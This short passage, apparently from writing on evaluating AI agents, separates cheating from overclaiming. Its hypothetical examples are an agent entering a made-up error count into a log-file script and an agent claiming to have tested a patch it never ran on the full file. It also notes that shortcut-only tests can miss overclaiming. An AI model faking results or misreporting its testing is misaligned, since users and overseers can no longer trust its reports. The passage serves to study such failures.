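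Cheating and overclaiming can occur separately. An agent that typed a made-up error count into the log-file script would be cheating even if it told the user. An agent that made an honest attempt but reported testing a patch it had never run on the full file would be overclaiming. A test that checks only for shortcuts might still give that agent a perfect score.
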